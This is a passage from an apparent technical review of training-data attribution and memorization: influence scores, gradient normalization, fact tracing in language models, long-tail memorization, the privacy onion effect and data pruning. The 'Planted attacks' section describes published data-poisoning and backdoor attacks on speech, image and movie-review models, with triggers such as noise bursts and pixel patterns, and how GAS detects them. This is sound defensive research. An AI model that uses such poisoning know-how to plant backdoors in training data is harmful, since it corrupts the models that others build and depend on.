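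Tests with planted errors can also slightly underestimate a method, as a result from Pleiss and colleagues suggests. They flipped 20 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100, removed the images that their method flagged and trained a network on the rest. Its test error was 34.5 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for a network trained on all the images with their original labels. The method had probably also removed some images whose original labels were wrong or ambiguous, which the detection test would have counted as false alarms.

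The isolation forest's large advantage on the crescents did not appear when Chhabra and colleagues tested both methods on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from online workers. They removed the 5 percent of images that each method selected, then retrained. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 57.4 percent to 61.4 percent with the gradient norm and 61.0 percent with the isolation forest. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, where 40 percent of the labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 82.3 percent to 83.0 percent with the gradient norm and 83.7 percent with the isolation forest.

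These figures measure accuracy, not how many errors each method found. On the noisiest version, removing 2,500 of the 50,000 images must have left at least 17,000 wrong labels. All eleven methods compared also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at least two points, so the gain is not specific to gradient norms.

### Planted attacks

An attacker can add malicious examples to training data so that the model gives a wrong answer on a chosen target. If the attack works with only a few examples, together they must have a large effect on the target. This makes attacks a better test of real influence than flipped labels, whose effect on the model is usually unknown.

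Hammoudeh and Lowd used retraining to test how 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes affected networks that classify frogs and airplanes. Networks trained only on frogs and airplanes sorted handwritten digits into the two classes almost evenly. After training with the zeros, the networks classified every new zero as an airplane. The zeros clearly caused this change, but plain influence scores underestimated their effect because these scores penalize examples with low loss.

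Detection also depended on when each example was scored. In the third epoch, the median loss on the zeros varied by a factor of about ten million. The original form of TracIn scores an example only on the steps that use it, so a zero used early in the epoch could score far higher than a similar one used later. Scoring every example at the same checkpoints removed this difference and improved detection.

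Hammoudeh and Lowd's main correction, which they call renormalization, keeps only the direction of each gradient. Applied to TracIn, it gives

$$\text{GAS}(a,b) = \sum_t \eta_t \cos\big(g_a^{(t)},\, g_b^{(t)}\big)$$

apart from a constant. The sum is over checkpoints, and $b$ is the attacked example with the wrong answer that the model gives it. An example ranks high if its gradient points in the same direction as the target's throughout training, even if both gradients are small for most of that time.

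They tested the method on four published attacks:

- In a set of spoken digits, a short burst of noise at the start of a recording made the model hear the next higher digit.
- In photographs, a faint pattern or a few changed pixels made the model choose the wrong class. There were 150 malicious images among 10,000.
- In movie reviews, 50 altered texts among about 67,000 changed the model's judgment of a chosen phrase.
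- In another set of photographs, 50 subtly altered images with correct labels, out of 25,000, made the model misclassify one particular image.

Given the target, GAS or a variant of it found the malicious examples almost perfectly in the speech and text attacks, and found most of them in both photograph attacks. Renormalization also raised the detection scores of the methods that use only the finished model, typically by a factor of about ten and in one case by 600. The score cannot exceed 1, so the plain method must have been close to useless in that case, scoring below 0.002.

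Gradient norm alone was a poor sign of an attack. In the speech data, some clean recordings had longer gradients than any malicious recording. A few layers with longer gradients can also dominate the comparison. In one network, the first and last layers had 0.04 percent of the parameters but contributed more than half the length of the target's gradient. The variant of GAS therefore normalizes each layer separately. The same change improved detection with renormalized influence functions by up to 3.5 times.

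Wrong labels and attacks call for opposite treatment of the gradient norm because their examples relate differently to the rest of the data. An isolated wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar images, so its gradient stays large until the network memorizes it. Malicious examples usually share a pattern that a network can learn quickly, so training on each one reduces the loss on the others. Like near copies, they can each have a small gradient but a large combined effect. A search for high-norm outliers would probably find the wrong labels and miss the attack.

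### Tracing facts to their sources

In a language model's training data, the known answer can be a passage that states a fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the attribution method TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which two or three on average stated the fact.

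TrackStar adjusts each parameter's gradient for its typical size, compresses the gradients and corrects for curvature. The curvature correction also reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those related to the wording of the question. TrackStar then scales the gradients to unit length, so the score is a cosine.

Chang and colleagues used reciprocal rank to measure how well a method finds a sentence that states the fact. The score is 1 if the top result states it, 1/2 if the second result is the first to do so, and so on. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the top ten results separately, starting from the same model each time, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

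| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability of the right answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52 |
| BM25 (matching words) | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | +0.65 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 |

Dividing each gradient by its norm made the reciprocal rank about four times as high and almost doubled the influence. The difference was larger when the search covered all 365 million passages in the model's training data. With the per-parameter adjustment but no curvature correction, the dot product had a reciprocal rank of 0.003 and its passages raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04 points, compared with 0.252 and 1.95 points for the cosine. Without normalization, the method often returned long, irrelevant passages, which tended to have large gradients because it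 summed the gradients of all their tokens.

Results also depend on how many sentences a method searches. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each query came with only 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure largely to TRAK's lack of unit normalization and the output function it differentiates. A larger collection contains more outliers, and a few are enough to fill a top-ten list.

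BM25, an old search method that doesn't use the model, was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact. But training on TrackStar's results raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's results, and more than training on the sentences known to state the fact.

Some of TrackStar's results suggest why. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. It did not state the fact, but it may have strengthened an association between the name and Ethiopia. In 62 percent of cases, a retrieved passage contained at least part of the answer, and such a passage could make the model more likely to give that answer to many questions.

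But the influence test measures what an extra training step on a passage adds to a finished model, not what the model would lose if it were trained without the passage. If the model has already learned a fact from a sentence, another step on that sentence may change little, even though removing every sentence that states the fact from training could keep the model from learning it. Chang and colleagues note a similar problem in the rankings. For very common facts, which the model probably learned early, TrackStar found fewer passages that stated the fact, perhaps because their gradients had become small by the end of training.

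### Removing a property from the training data

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test of influence functions that uses retraining to establish the right answer. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one language model on all the data and another without the sentences that had that property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence functions traced those queries to the removed sentences.

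The queries came in pairs that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two versions have in common. For two of the four constructions, influence on the correct version alone was not enough to find the relevant examples.

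Their largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the relevant sentences reduced its accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, from 86 to 54 percent, close to guessing, which confirms that the sentences mattered as a group. The next table shows the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, using the highest result from three influence methods.

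| Property | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Question word order, and words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and licensed texts | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, was the most consistent method. It was the best on all four constructions and slightly worse than TrackStar on facts. Plain gradient similarity, without a curvature correction, was the weakest. BM25 found sentences with "himself" or "herself" perfectly because it only had to match the word, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the constructions.

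Many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn that "himself" fits "the boy". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, while 19 percent mentioned both. A model might use such sentences to learn which answers are common. The test doesn't show whether they had this effect, because it did not remove them.

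Its standard for facts is also less certain than its standard for grammar. Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy by only 3.7 points on 601 facts in the mixed texts and by 3.2 points on 3,221 facts in Wikipedia, a net loss of about 22 and 103 facts. Yet Sindlinger and colleagues counted 52 and 261 facts that only the full model answered correctly, so about 30 and 158 others must have changed from wrong to right. They suggest that removing some names also removed likely wrong answers, so that a model trained on little text about Warsaw was less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Random differences between the two training runs may also have contributed. If so, some of the 52 and 261 facts did not really depend on the removed sentences, and no attribution method could have traced them to those sentences.

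### What dividing by the norm discards

A serious objection to normalization is that it removes the length of the gradient, which is part of an example's effect on the model during training. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that large gradients have large influences and object only to how heavily the usual scores depend on them. Schioppa and colleagues give an example from ImageNet. For a photograph of strawberries, the pictures with the highest plain scores showed strawberries with odd shapes or with other objects, while those with the highest normalized scores showed more ordinary strawberries. They thought the unusual pictures had large gradients because the model could learn a lot from them.

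TrackStar's results count against this objection, at least for tracing facts. The one-step test doesn't limit how much a passage may change the rest of the model, so passages with large general effects should do well on it. Chang and colleagues were therefore somewhat surprised that normalization improved the results, and they conclude that it removes noise.

Compression alone could produce that much noise. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which changes the cosine between two unrelated gradients by roughly $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 0.004. Long gradients magnify such errors. If one passage's gradient has length 100 and all the others have length 1, the error changes that passage's score by 0.4, enough to rank it above a relevant passage with a cosine of 0.3. Even if only one passage in 100,000 were such an outlier, the training data would contain about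 3,650 of them.

The one-step test may also underestimate the influence of outliers. The model's optimizer, Adafactor, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, and its standard version also limits the size of the whole update. If the extra step had the same limit, a passage with a very large gradient would have moved the model little farther than any other passage, and the test would mostly have compared gradient directions. In normal training, each step combines the gradients of many passages, and a passage with a large gradient affects the step's direction more.

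Normalization can also create artifacts. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22 percent of the top-ranked sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to unit normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. If training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a fragment of a few tokens has little effect on the training step, but after normalization it can rank above a full paragraph about the city. All three influence methods in the study used normalization, so the results don't show whether unnormalized scores would have done better or worse on the same facts.

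## Retraining without the memorized examples

In ordinary training data, nobody knows beforehand which examples matter, so the most direct test is to remove some and retrain. When researchers removed the examples that a network had memorized, its accuracy fell somewhat more than when they removed the same number of random examples. Some outliers therefore have a real effect. But in the one experiment that traced the drop in accuracy to individual predictions, nearly all of it was on a small group of test images, most of which closely resembled one of the removed images.

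### Rare cases with a single example

Networks often fit the labels of even very odd or mislabeled training examples. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a network may have to do this to be as accurate as possible. The argument, known as the long-tail theory, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common, but the many rare ones together make up a substantial part of the data.

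Some rare subpopulations contribute exactly one example to the training set, which Feldman calls a singleton. If a singleton's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the network can only get it right by memorizing it. Memorizing it helps on new data if similar examples come up later. In a training set of $n$ examples, a singleton may come from an atypical subpopulation with a frequency of about $1/n$, so another member appears about once in every $n$ new examples. Or it may be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that another member will almost never appear. With only one example and unknown frequencies, the learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases.

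In a small example adapted from the paper, half of the data come from 500 atypical subpopulations and the other half from 500,000 outlier subpopulations. Each subpopulation has one of two labels, chosen at random, so a learner that hasn't memorized a subpopulation's label can only guess. The training set has 1,000 examples.

| | Atypical | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 500 | 500,000 |
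| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 184 | 500 |
| Accuracy gained by memorizing one singleton (points) | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Accuracy gained by memorizing all of them (points) | 9.2 | 0.025 |

A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the 500 outliers and lose almost nothing. One that doesn't know them must memorize all 684 singletons to benefit from the 184 useful ones. If it refuses to memorize any, its error rises from about 34 to 43 percent. (The error is high even with memorization because most subpopulations are missing from the training set.)

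Feldman proved a general version of this result. Each singleton that a learner gets wrong adds at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has contributed exactly one example. In the small case, 27 percent of singletons are atypical, so $\tau_1$ is about 0.27 in 1,000. A learner that guesses gets 342 singletons wrong, and $342 \times 0.00027$ gives the same loss of 9.2 points.

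Both kinds of singleton have a memorization score of 0.5, since the learner is always right about the example after training on it and right half the time otherwise. Yet memorizing an atypical one improves overall accuracy a thousand times as much as memorizing the other kind. In this model, no score computed from the training data, including the gradient norm, can separate the two. Real photographs may give some hints, such as being too blurry to show anything, but we can't tell from an unusual picture how often others like it will appear.

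The accuracy lost by not memorizing depends on how the subpopulations' frequencies are distributed. For a more realistic case, Feldman took 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the $i$-th most common having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the examples are then singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15 percent. If no subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, the loss is negligible, even when the training set contains many singletons.

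The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. If 10 percent of the labels in the small case are wrong, a memorized label is right 90 percent of the time, which is still better than guessing. The gain from memorizing shrinks from 9.2 to 7.4 points, and the learner memorizes the wrong labels along with the right ones. In a common subpopulation, however, memorizing a wrong label can only do harm, because the other examples reveal the correct one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* adds that memorization may lower performance when a large share of the labels is wrong.

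A learner may also have to store much irrelevant detail. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) describes a 2021 proof by Brown and colleagues about groups of examples with $d$ yes-or-no features, where only some of the features define each group. A learner that sees one example of a group must store on the order of $d$ bits about it, although most of those bits are irrelevant to the task.

There was already some indirect evidence for the theory. Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model doesn't depend strongly on any one example, so it rules out memorizing individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. But private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy by itself.

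To apply to real networks, the theory must also assume that memorizing a training example changes the predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. This holds for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided each subpopulation forms a tight cluster, and Feldman argued that it probably holds for deep networks. It failed in the earlier regression model where the mislabeled example A had a feature of its own, since memorizing A changed no other prediction in the data. Only experiments can show whether real networks behave more like the nearest-example classifier or the regression model.

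### Thousands of networks on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, ran that experiment. For each training example $a$ and each test example $b$, they wanted to know how much $a$ raised the probability that a network classified $b$ correctly:

$$\text{infl}(a,b) = \Pr[\,b \text{ correct} \mid a \text{ in training}\,] - \Pr[\,b \text{ correct} \mid a \text{ not in training}\,]$$

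When $b = a$, this is the memorization score. Estimating every score to within 0.1 by removing one example at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would take about 5 million training runs.

They reduced the computation by using the same networks for all the examples. Each network trained on a random 70 percent of the data. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks, so about 1,400 had trained on any given image and 600 had not. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of that image's effect on every test image, and the same networks can be regrouped for the next image. The standard error of an ImageNet estimate is at most about 0.024. For MNIST and CIFAR-100, they trained 4,000 networks each.

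This estimator doesn't use gradients, so a large gradient norm cannot inflate its scores. But it measures an image's effect when 30 percent of the data are missing, which differs from the effect of deleting the image from the full dataset. Suppose a network needs only one of two nearly identical photographs to label both correctly. Deleting one from the full dataset changes nothing. In the subsampled version, the other photograph is also missing 30 percent of the time, so each gets a memorization score of up to 0.3. Some images therefore count as memorized even though they have a replacement in the full dataset.

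### Removing a third of ImageNet

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang looked at the images and found that those with scores near 0 were clearly typical, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled. Retraining without the images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of images was removed at random.

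The difference is modest. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. Removing about 410,000 memorized training images led to about 1,700 fewer correct answers on the test set, compared with about 1,300 fewer after removing a random set. The memorized set includes mislabeled images, and removing those may have helped, which would partly offset the harm from losing the useful ones.

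Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing the random set lowered accuracy less because most of its images were easy and added nothing. This can't be the whole explanation. A random 32 percent also contains about 32 percent of the memorized images. If only those mattered and their effects were additive, random removal should have lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points instead of 2.6. The easy images must matter too, at least when hundreds of thousands of them are removed at once.

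Another retraining result supports the same conclusion. Schioppa and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by self-influence, the gradient-based counterpart of the memorization score, and retrained without those at one end or the other. Removing the photographs with the lowest self-influence hurt accuracy more than removing the same share with the highest. A single clear photograph of a school bus has many replacements, but removing all the clearest photographs removes the replacements too. Photographs with high self-influence include mislabeled and cluttered ones, whose removal does less harm.

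On text, examples with high self-influence were more useful than average. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the long-tail theory on language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorization. Removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

These comparisons measure slightly different things. An example can be more useful than a random one but, as part of a large group, less useful than the easiest examples. The score used to choose the group also matters, because studies disagree about how closely gradient scores follow memorization.

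### Test images that depend on one training image

The long-tail theory predicts that a network classifies some test images correctly mainly because it memorized one particular training image. The overall loss in accuracy doesn't show whether this happens. Feldman and Zhang therefore searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

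| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

Chance probably explains few of these pairs. The threshold is about six standard errors above zero for ImageNet, and when Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 search twice with separate sets of 2,000 networks, about 82 percent of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Other network designs of similar accuracy gave similar results. In most pairs, the two images clearly resemble each other. MNIST has few pairs, as expected, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

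On CIFAR-100, 100 networks were trained on all 50,000 training images, and another 100 were trained without the images that appeared in the pairs, of which there were at most 1,015.

| Test images | Accuracy with the images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Removing 2 percent of the data caused a large loss of 2.54 points, so these outliers clearly had a real effect. Almost all of it was on the 888 test images, which account for 2.38 points. The other 9,112 test images account for the remaining 0.16, which is within the margin of error. In the retraining check for RelatIF, by contrast, deleting an outlier that influence functions ranked first shifted the whole model.

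Any one training image has a correspondingly small effect on overall accuracy. An image that raises the probability of a correct answer on one test image by 30 percentage points adds 0.003 points to accuracy on a test set of 10,000. The CIFAR-100 networks' accuracy varied by 0.28 points from one training run to the next, almost a hundred times as much. Deleting the training image would therefore have no visible effect on overall accuracy, even though the network's answer for one test image depended on it.

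Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effects on this particular test set, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on a new one. But the test set is too small to show how useful every memorized image is. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has on average only 0.2 members in a test set of 10,000. CIFAR-100 had 18,099 training images with memorization scores above 0.25. If each were the only training example of such a subpopulation, about 3,600 test images would depend on them, but the search found 888. Very roughly, perhaps a quarter of the memorized images were useful in this way, or more if many effects fell below the search's threshold.

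They also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorized images instead of 18,099. The fixed features already placed memorized images close to others of the same class, so the last layer could classify them without memorizing them. Removing an image from the last layer's training data doesn't remove what the earlier layers learned from it. Attribution methods that use only the last layer may miss most of an example's effect for the same reason.

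### Near copies in the test set

One objection is that the strongest training-test pairs may come from careless data collection. Feldman and Zhang report that when a training image raised the probability of a correct answer on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series. CIFAR-100 has many near duplicates. A network that recognizes a test photograph because it memorized another shot of the same scene has learned little about rare kinds of object.

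More than 80 percent of the influences were below that level, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources. The objection therefore weakens the evidence but does not invalidate it. The strongest pairs account for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy, so the 2.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 would be smaller with a cleaner test set.

An effect that depends on near duplicates is not an artifact in the sense used here, because the network's prediction does change when the training copy is missing. But the size of the effect depends on whether the test set happens to contain a copy, so it is a poor guide to how useful the image would be elsewhere.

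### Near copies in the training set

Copies within the training data have the opposite effect on the scores, and can make an example look unimportant even though the model has memorized its content. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues measured this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model. They used 1,000 ordinary questions with answers, plus 100 questions that each appeared with five versions of the answer: the original and four copies, each with one random word or part of a word replaced.

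They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model on random halves of these 1,500 records. They defined a record's self-influence as the average rise in loss on that record when it was left out of the training half. To measure how well a model had memorized an answer, they also asked it the question and scored its reply against the original with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and is 1 for identical texts.

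| | Unique records | Records with near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU score of the model's reply | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records that the model could reproduce best had about a third of the self-influence. When one version was missing from the training data, there was a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of the other four was still there, so the absence made little difference. The other versions also had influences almost as large as the record's own, which is why the ratio in the last row is close to 1.

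When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model repeated most of an answer that had near copies in the training data, but it gave the wrong inventor and date, for a BLEU score of 0.499. The answer about Brett Favre's retirement appeared only once in training, and the model's reply scored 0.086, hardly more than the 0.062 it scored on a question it had never trained on.

Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. They trained 1,000 networks on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and looked for images with high self-influence that another training image influenced almost as much. In the clearest case, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. In the next five cases, the other image was also a near duplicate.

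Self-influence is therefore a good measure of what deleting one record would do, but it doesn't reliably show how well the model knows the record's content. Likewise, in the six-point data, deleting either copy of B had a small effect, while deleting both had a large one. Someone who wants a text removed from a model needs to know the effect of deleting every near copy, which neither the self-influence nor the gradient norm of a single copy shows.

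### Rare examples in new combinations

So far, a memorized example has helped only with test examples that closely resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can help with many more if the model can combine what it has memorized.

Suppose each example's label is the sum of the values of its features. If a training example has one rare feature and several common ones, a model can learn the common features' values from other examples and subtract them from the label to find the rare feature's value. If it learns a second rare feature's value from another example, it can predict the label of a new example that contains both, even though the two never appeared together in training. Zhou and colleagues proved that a linear model that fits its training data as closely as possible can do this for features that appear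 only once in that data.

The same applies to the mislabeled example A in the regression model. Deleting A would change the prediction for any new example that shared A's own feature. The effect measured on a test set would therefore range from none to large, depending on how many such examples it contained. Because A's label was wrong, all those predictions would be wrong too. In the theorem, each singleton's label noise also passes into every combination. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a combination of $t$ features seen once each can have an expected squared error of up to about $\sigma^2 t$.

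Experiments with neural networks gave similar results on simple tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add three handwritten digits, where 9 was the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results could add combinations it had never seen, provided it had seen each digit often enough. A network that processed all three images together did much worse.

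They then added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with each kind of character appearing exactly once in training. The network that processed images separately could predict sums involving two such characters, but only if it had memorized its training data. It did significantly worse when a heavy penalty on large parameters prevented memorization. However, sums of digits are very different from ordinary language or photographs, and the benefit depended on a network design that suited the task.

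Memorization can also make a rare example less useful. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues showed in 2025 that it is particularly harmful when the data contain a misleading regularity. For instance, most photographs of cows might show grass, and a few a beach. A network can then recognize most cows by the grass and memorize the beach photographs one by one. Its training loss is then close to zero, so there is no longer any reason for training to replace the rule about grass with a better one.

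Retraining such a network without the beach photographs might change little except its predictions for those photographs. The photographs are still useful, because they are the only evidence in the data that the rule is wrong. Their measured effect is small because the network memorized them, and a training method that made it learn from them instead could make that effect much larger.

### Removing outliers creates new ones

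An example is an outlier only relative to the rest of the data, so deleting some examples can turn others into outliers. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with an attack used to infer whether a network was trained on a given image. The attack compares the network's output on the image with the outputs of other networks, some trained on the image and some not. It works best on images whose predictions change a lot when the images are included in training, so it identifies much the same images as the memorization score.

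They used 200,000 networks to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images was to the attack. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images, most of them atypical or mislabeled, trained new networks and repeated the attack. The next table shows the share of training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of the images outside the training set.

| Images attacked | Share identified |
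|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The other 45,000, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The other 45,000, after the removal and retraining | 0.6% |

Removing the 5,000 most exposed images reduced the attack's success by a factor of only about two and a half, because images that had been safe became exposed. If each image's exposure were fixed, the reduction would have been fifteenfold. Test accuracy fell by at most two points.

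Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Measurement noise was negligible, since two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The effect also remained after they deleted 5,275 duplicates.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether removing the memorized images exposed others by freeing the network's capacity to memorize. They replaced the removed images with 5,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. The remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed just as exposed, so freed capacity doesn't explain the effect.

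For each of the ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding duplicates, a few neighbors accounted for much of the increase. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's accuracy on these ten from 71 to 90 percent. Removing only the 25 most relevant images for each one raised it to 82 percent. For ten random images, removing the 25 most relevant ones raised accuracy less, from 67 to 71 percent.

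The long-tail theory offers an explanation for this. Suppose a subpopulation has two training images, one stranger than the other. The network can partly infer the less strange image's label from the stranger one, so the less strange image has a low memorization score. Removing the stranger image leaves the other as a singleton that the network has to memorize, which changes its counterfactual effect even though the image itself is the same.

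This makes it hard to clean a dataset of outliers by deleting the top of a ranking. Carlini and colleagues also tried removing 100 images at a time and remeasuring exposure after each round. After 50 rounds, more than 80 percent of the removed images were the same as when they had removed all 5,000 at once, and the remaining 45,000 were just as exposed.

It also complicates requests to delete personal data. Some companies may try to meet these requests by unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to imitate one retrained without the data. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most unlearning methods imitate the retrained model less well the more strongly the original model had memorized the deleted examples. If the original model barely memorized an example, it already gives nearly the same predictions as a retrained one,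 so a company might decide not to act. But if other people later withdraw similar records, an example that once made little difference may become the only one of its kind, and removing it could then change the model's predictions.

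## Pruning by gradient and error scores

One way to test a score is to train a new model on the examples it ranks highest and compare it with a model trained on a random subset of the same size. If the first model is better, the score contains useful information. In such tests on images, networks performed almost as well when they trained without the examples that had the smallest errors. But the examples with the largest errors were often less useful than those ranked just below them. When some labels were wrong, networks trained mainly on the examples with the largest gradients performed very badly.

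### Forgetting counts

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) ranked images by their number of forgetting events, the times when a network went from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it. They checked an image only when it came up in a training batch, so the counts are lower bounds. They put images that the network never learned at the top of the ranking.

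In five training runs, the network never forgot roughly 31 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92 percent of the simpler MNIST digits. When Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20 percent of CIFAR-10, the images the network forgot most often were mislabeled, and it either forgot every mislabeled image at least once or never learned it.

They then retrained without the least forgotten images. Removing 30 percent of CIFAR-10 left accuracy about the same, and removing 35 percent lowered it by less than 0.2 percent. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed images at random instead. On MNIST they could remove up to 80 percent. A ranking from one network also worked for a larger network of a different design.

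Another experiment by Toneva and colleagues suggests why the easy images were dispensable. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 images with no forgetting events ("unforgettable") and 5,000 with at least one ("forgettable"). The network kept most of its accuracy on the unforgettable images while it trained on the forgettable ones, but lost much more on the forgettable images when the training switched. The harder images seem to contain most of what a network needs to classify the easy ones, but not vice versa.

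Toneva and colleagues removed blocks of 5,000 images with increasing numbers of forgetting events. Over most of the range, removing a more forgotten block reduced accuracy more. Accuracy fell less when they removed the most forgotten images, which suggests that some of those images had been lowering accuracy, perhaps because they were outliers or had wrong labels.

### The best subset leaves out the top

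Paul and colleagues obtained similar results without waiting for training to finish. They computed EL2N, their score for prediction error, after a few epochs, removed the lowest-scoring images and trained new networks on the rest. They could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. For removing a quarter of CIFAR-100, the paper reports no loss of accuracy in one passage and a 1 percent drop in another.

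The new networks trained for as many steps as before, so with half the data they saw each image twice as often and took just as long to train. The result is about how much data a network needs.

Paul and colleagues also tested whether the gradient norm is useful because of the prediction error or because of its other factor, which for the whole network is the sensitivity of the outputs to the parameters. They built label-free scores, some from this sensitivity alone and one from how far the predictions were from uniform. Networks trained on the half of CIFAR-10 that they chose with these scores were not significantly more accurate than networks trained on a random half. For pruning, then, a large gradient was informative because of the prediction error rather than the sensitivity.

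Pruning the lowest-scoring examples gives only weak evidence of whether the highest-scoring ones are ranked correctly. To test the high end, Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window of 20,000 consecutive images, 40 percent of the dataset. They started with the easiest images, which have the lowest scores, and moved the window toward the hardest. Accuracy rose until the window included the highest-scoring images. The best window left out about 500 of these, or 1 percent of the dataset. When they randomized 10 percent of the labels, the best window left out more.

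Sliding the window by 500 places replaces the 500 hardest images with 500 much easier ones at the other end. The gain shows that the hardest images were less useful than their replacements, but not whether they were harmful or merely useless. Paul and colleagues repeated the test with a window of half the dataset. With the original labels, leaving out the hardest images no longer helped, although including more of them brought diminishing gains.

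Training on only the small share of images with the highest scores made accuracy collapse. Paul and colleagues suspect that such a subset no longer covers the full range of the data. Ordinary side views of sedans, for example, resemble one another, so a network learns them early and each one gets a low score. Dropping a few of these images barely affects accuracy, but the network still needs some of them to learn what ordinary sedans look like.

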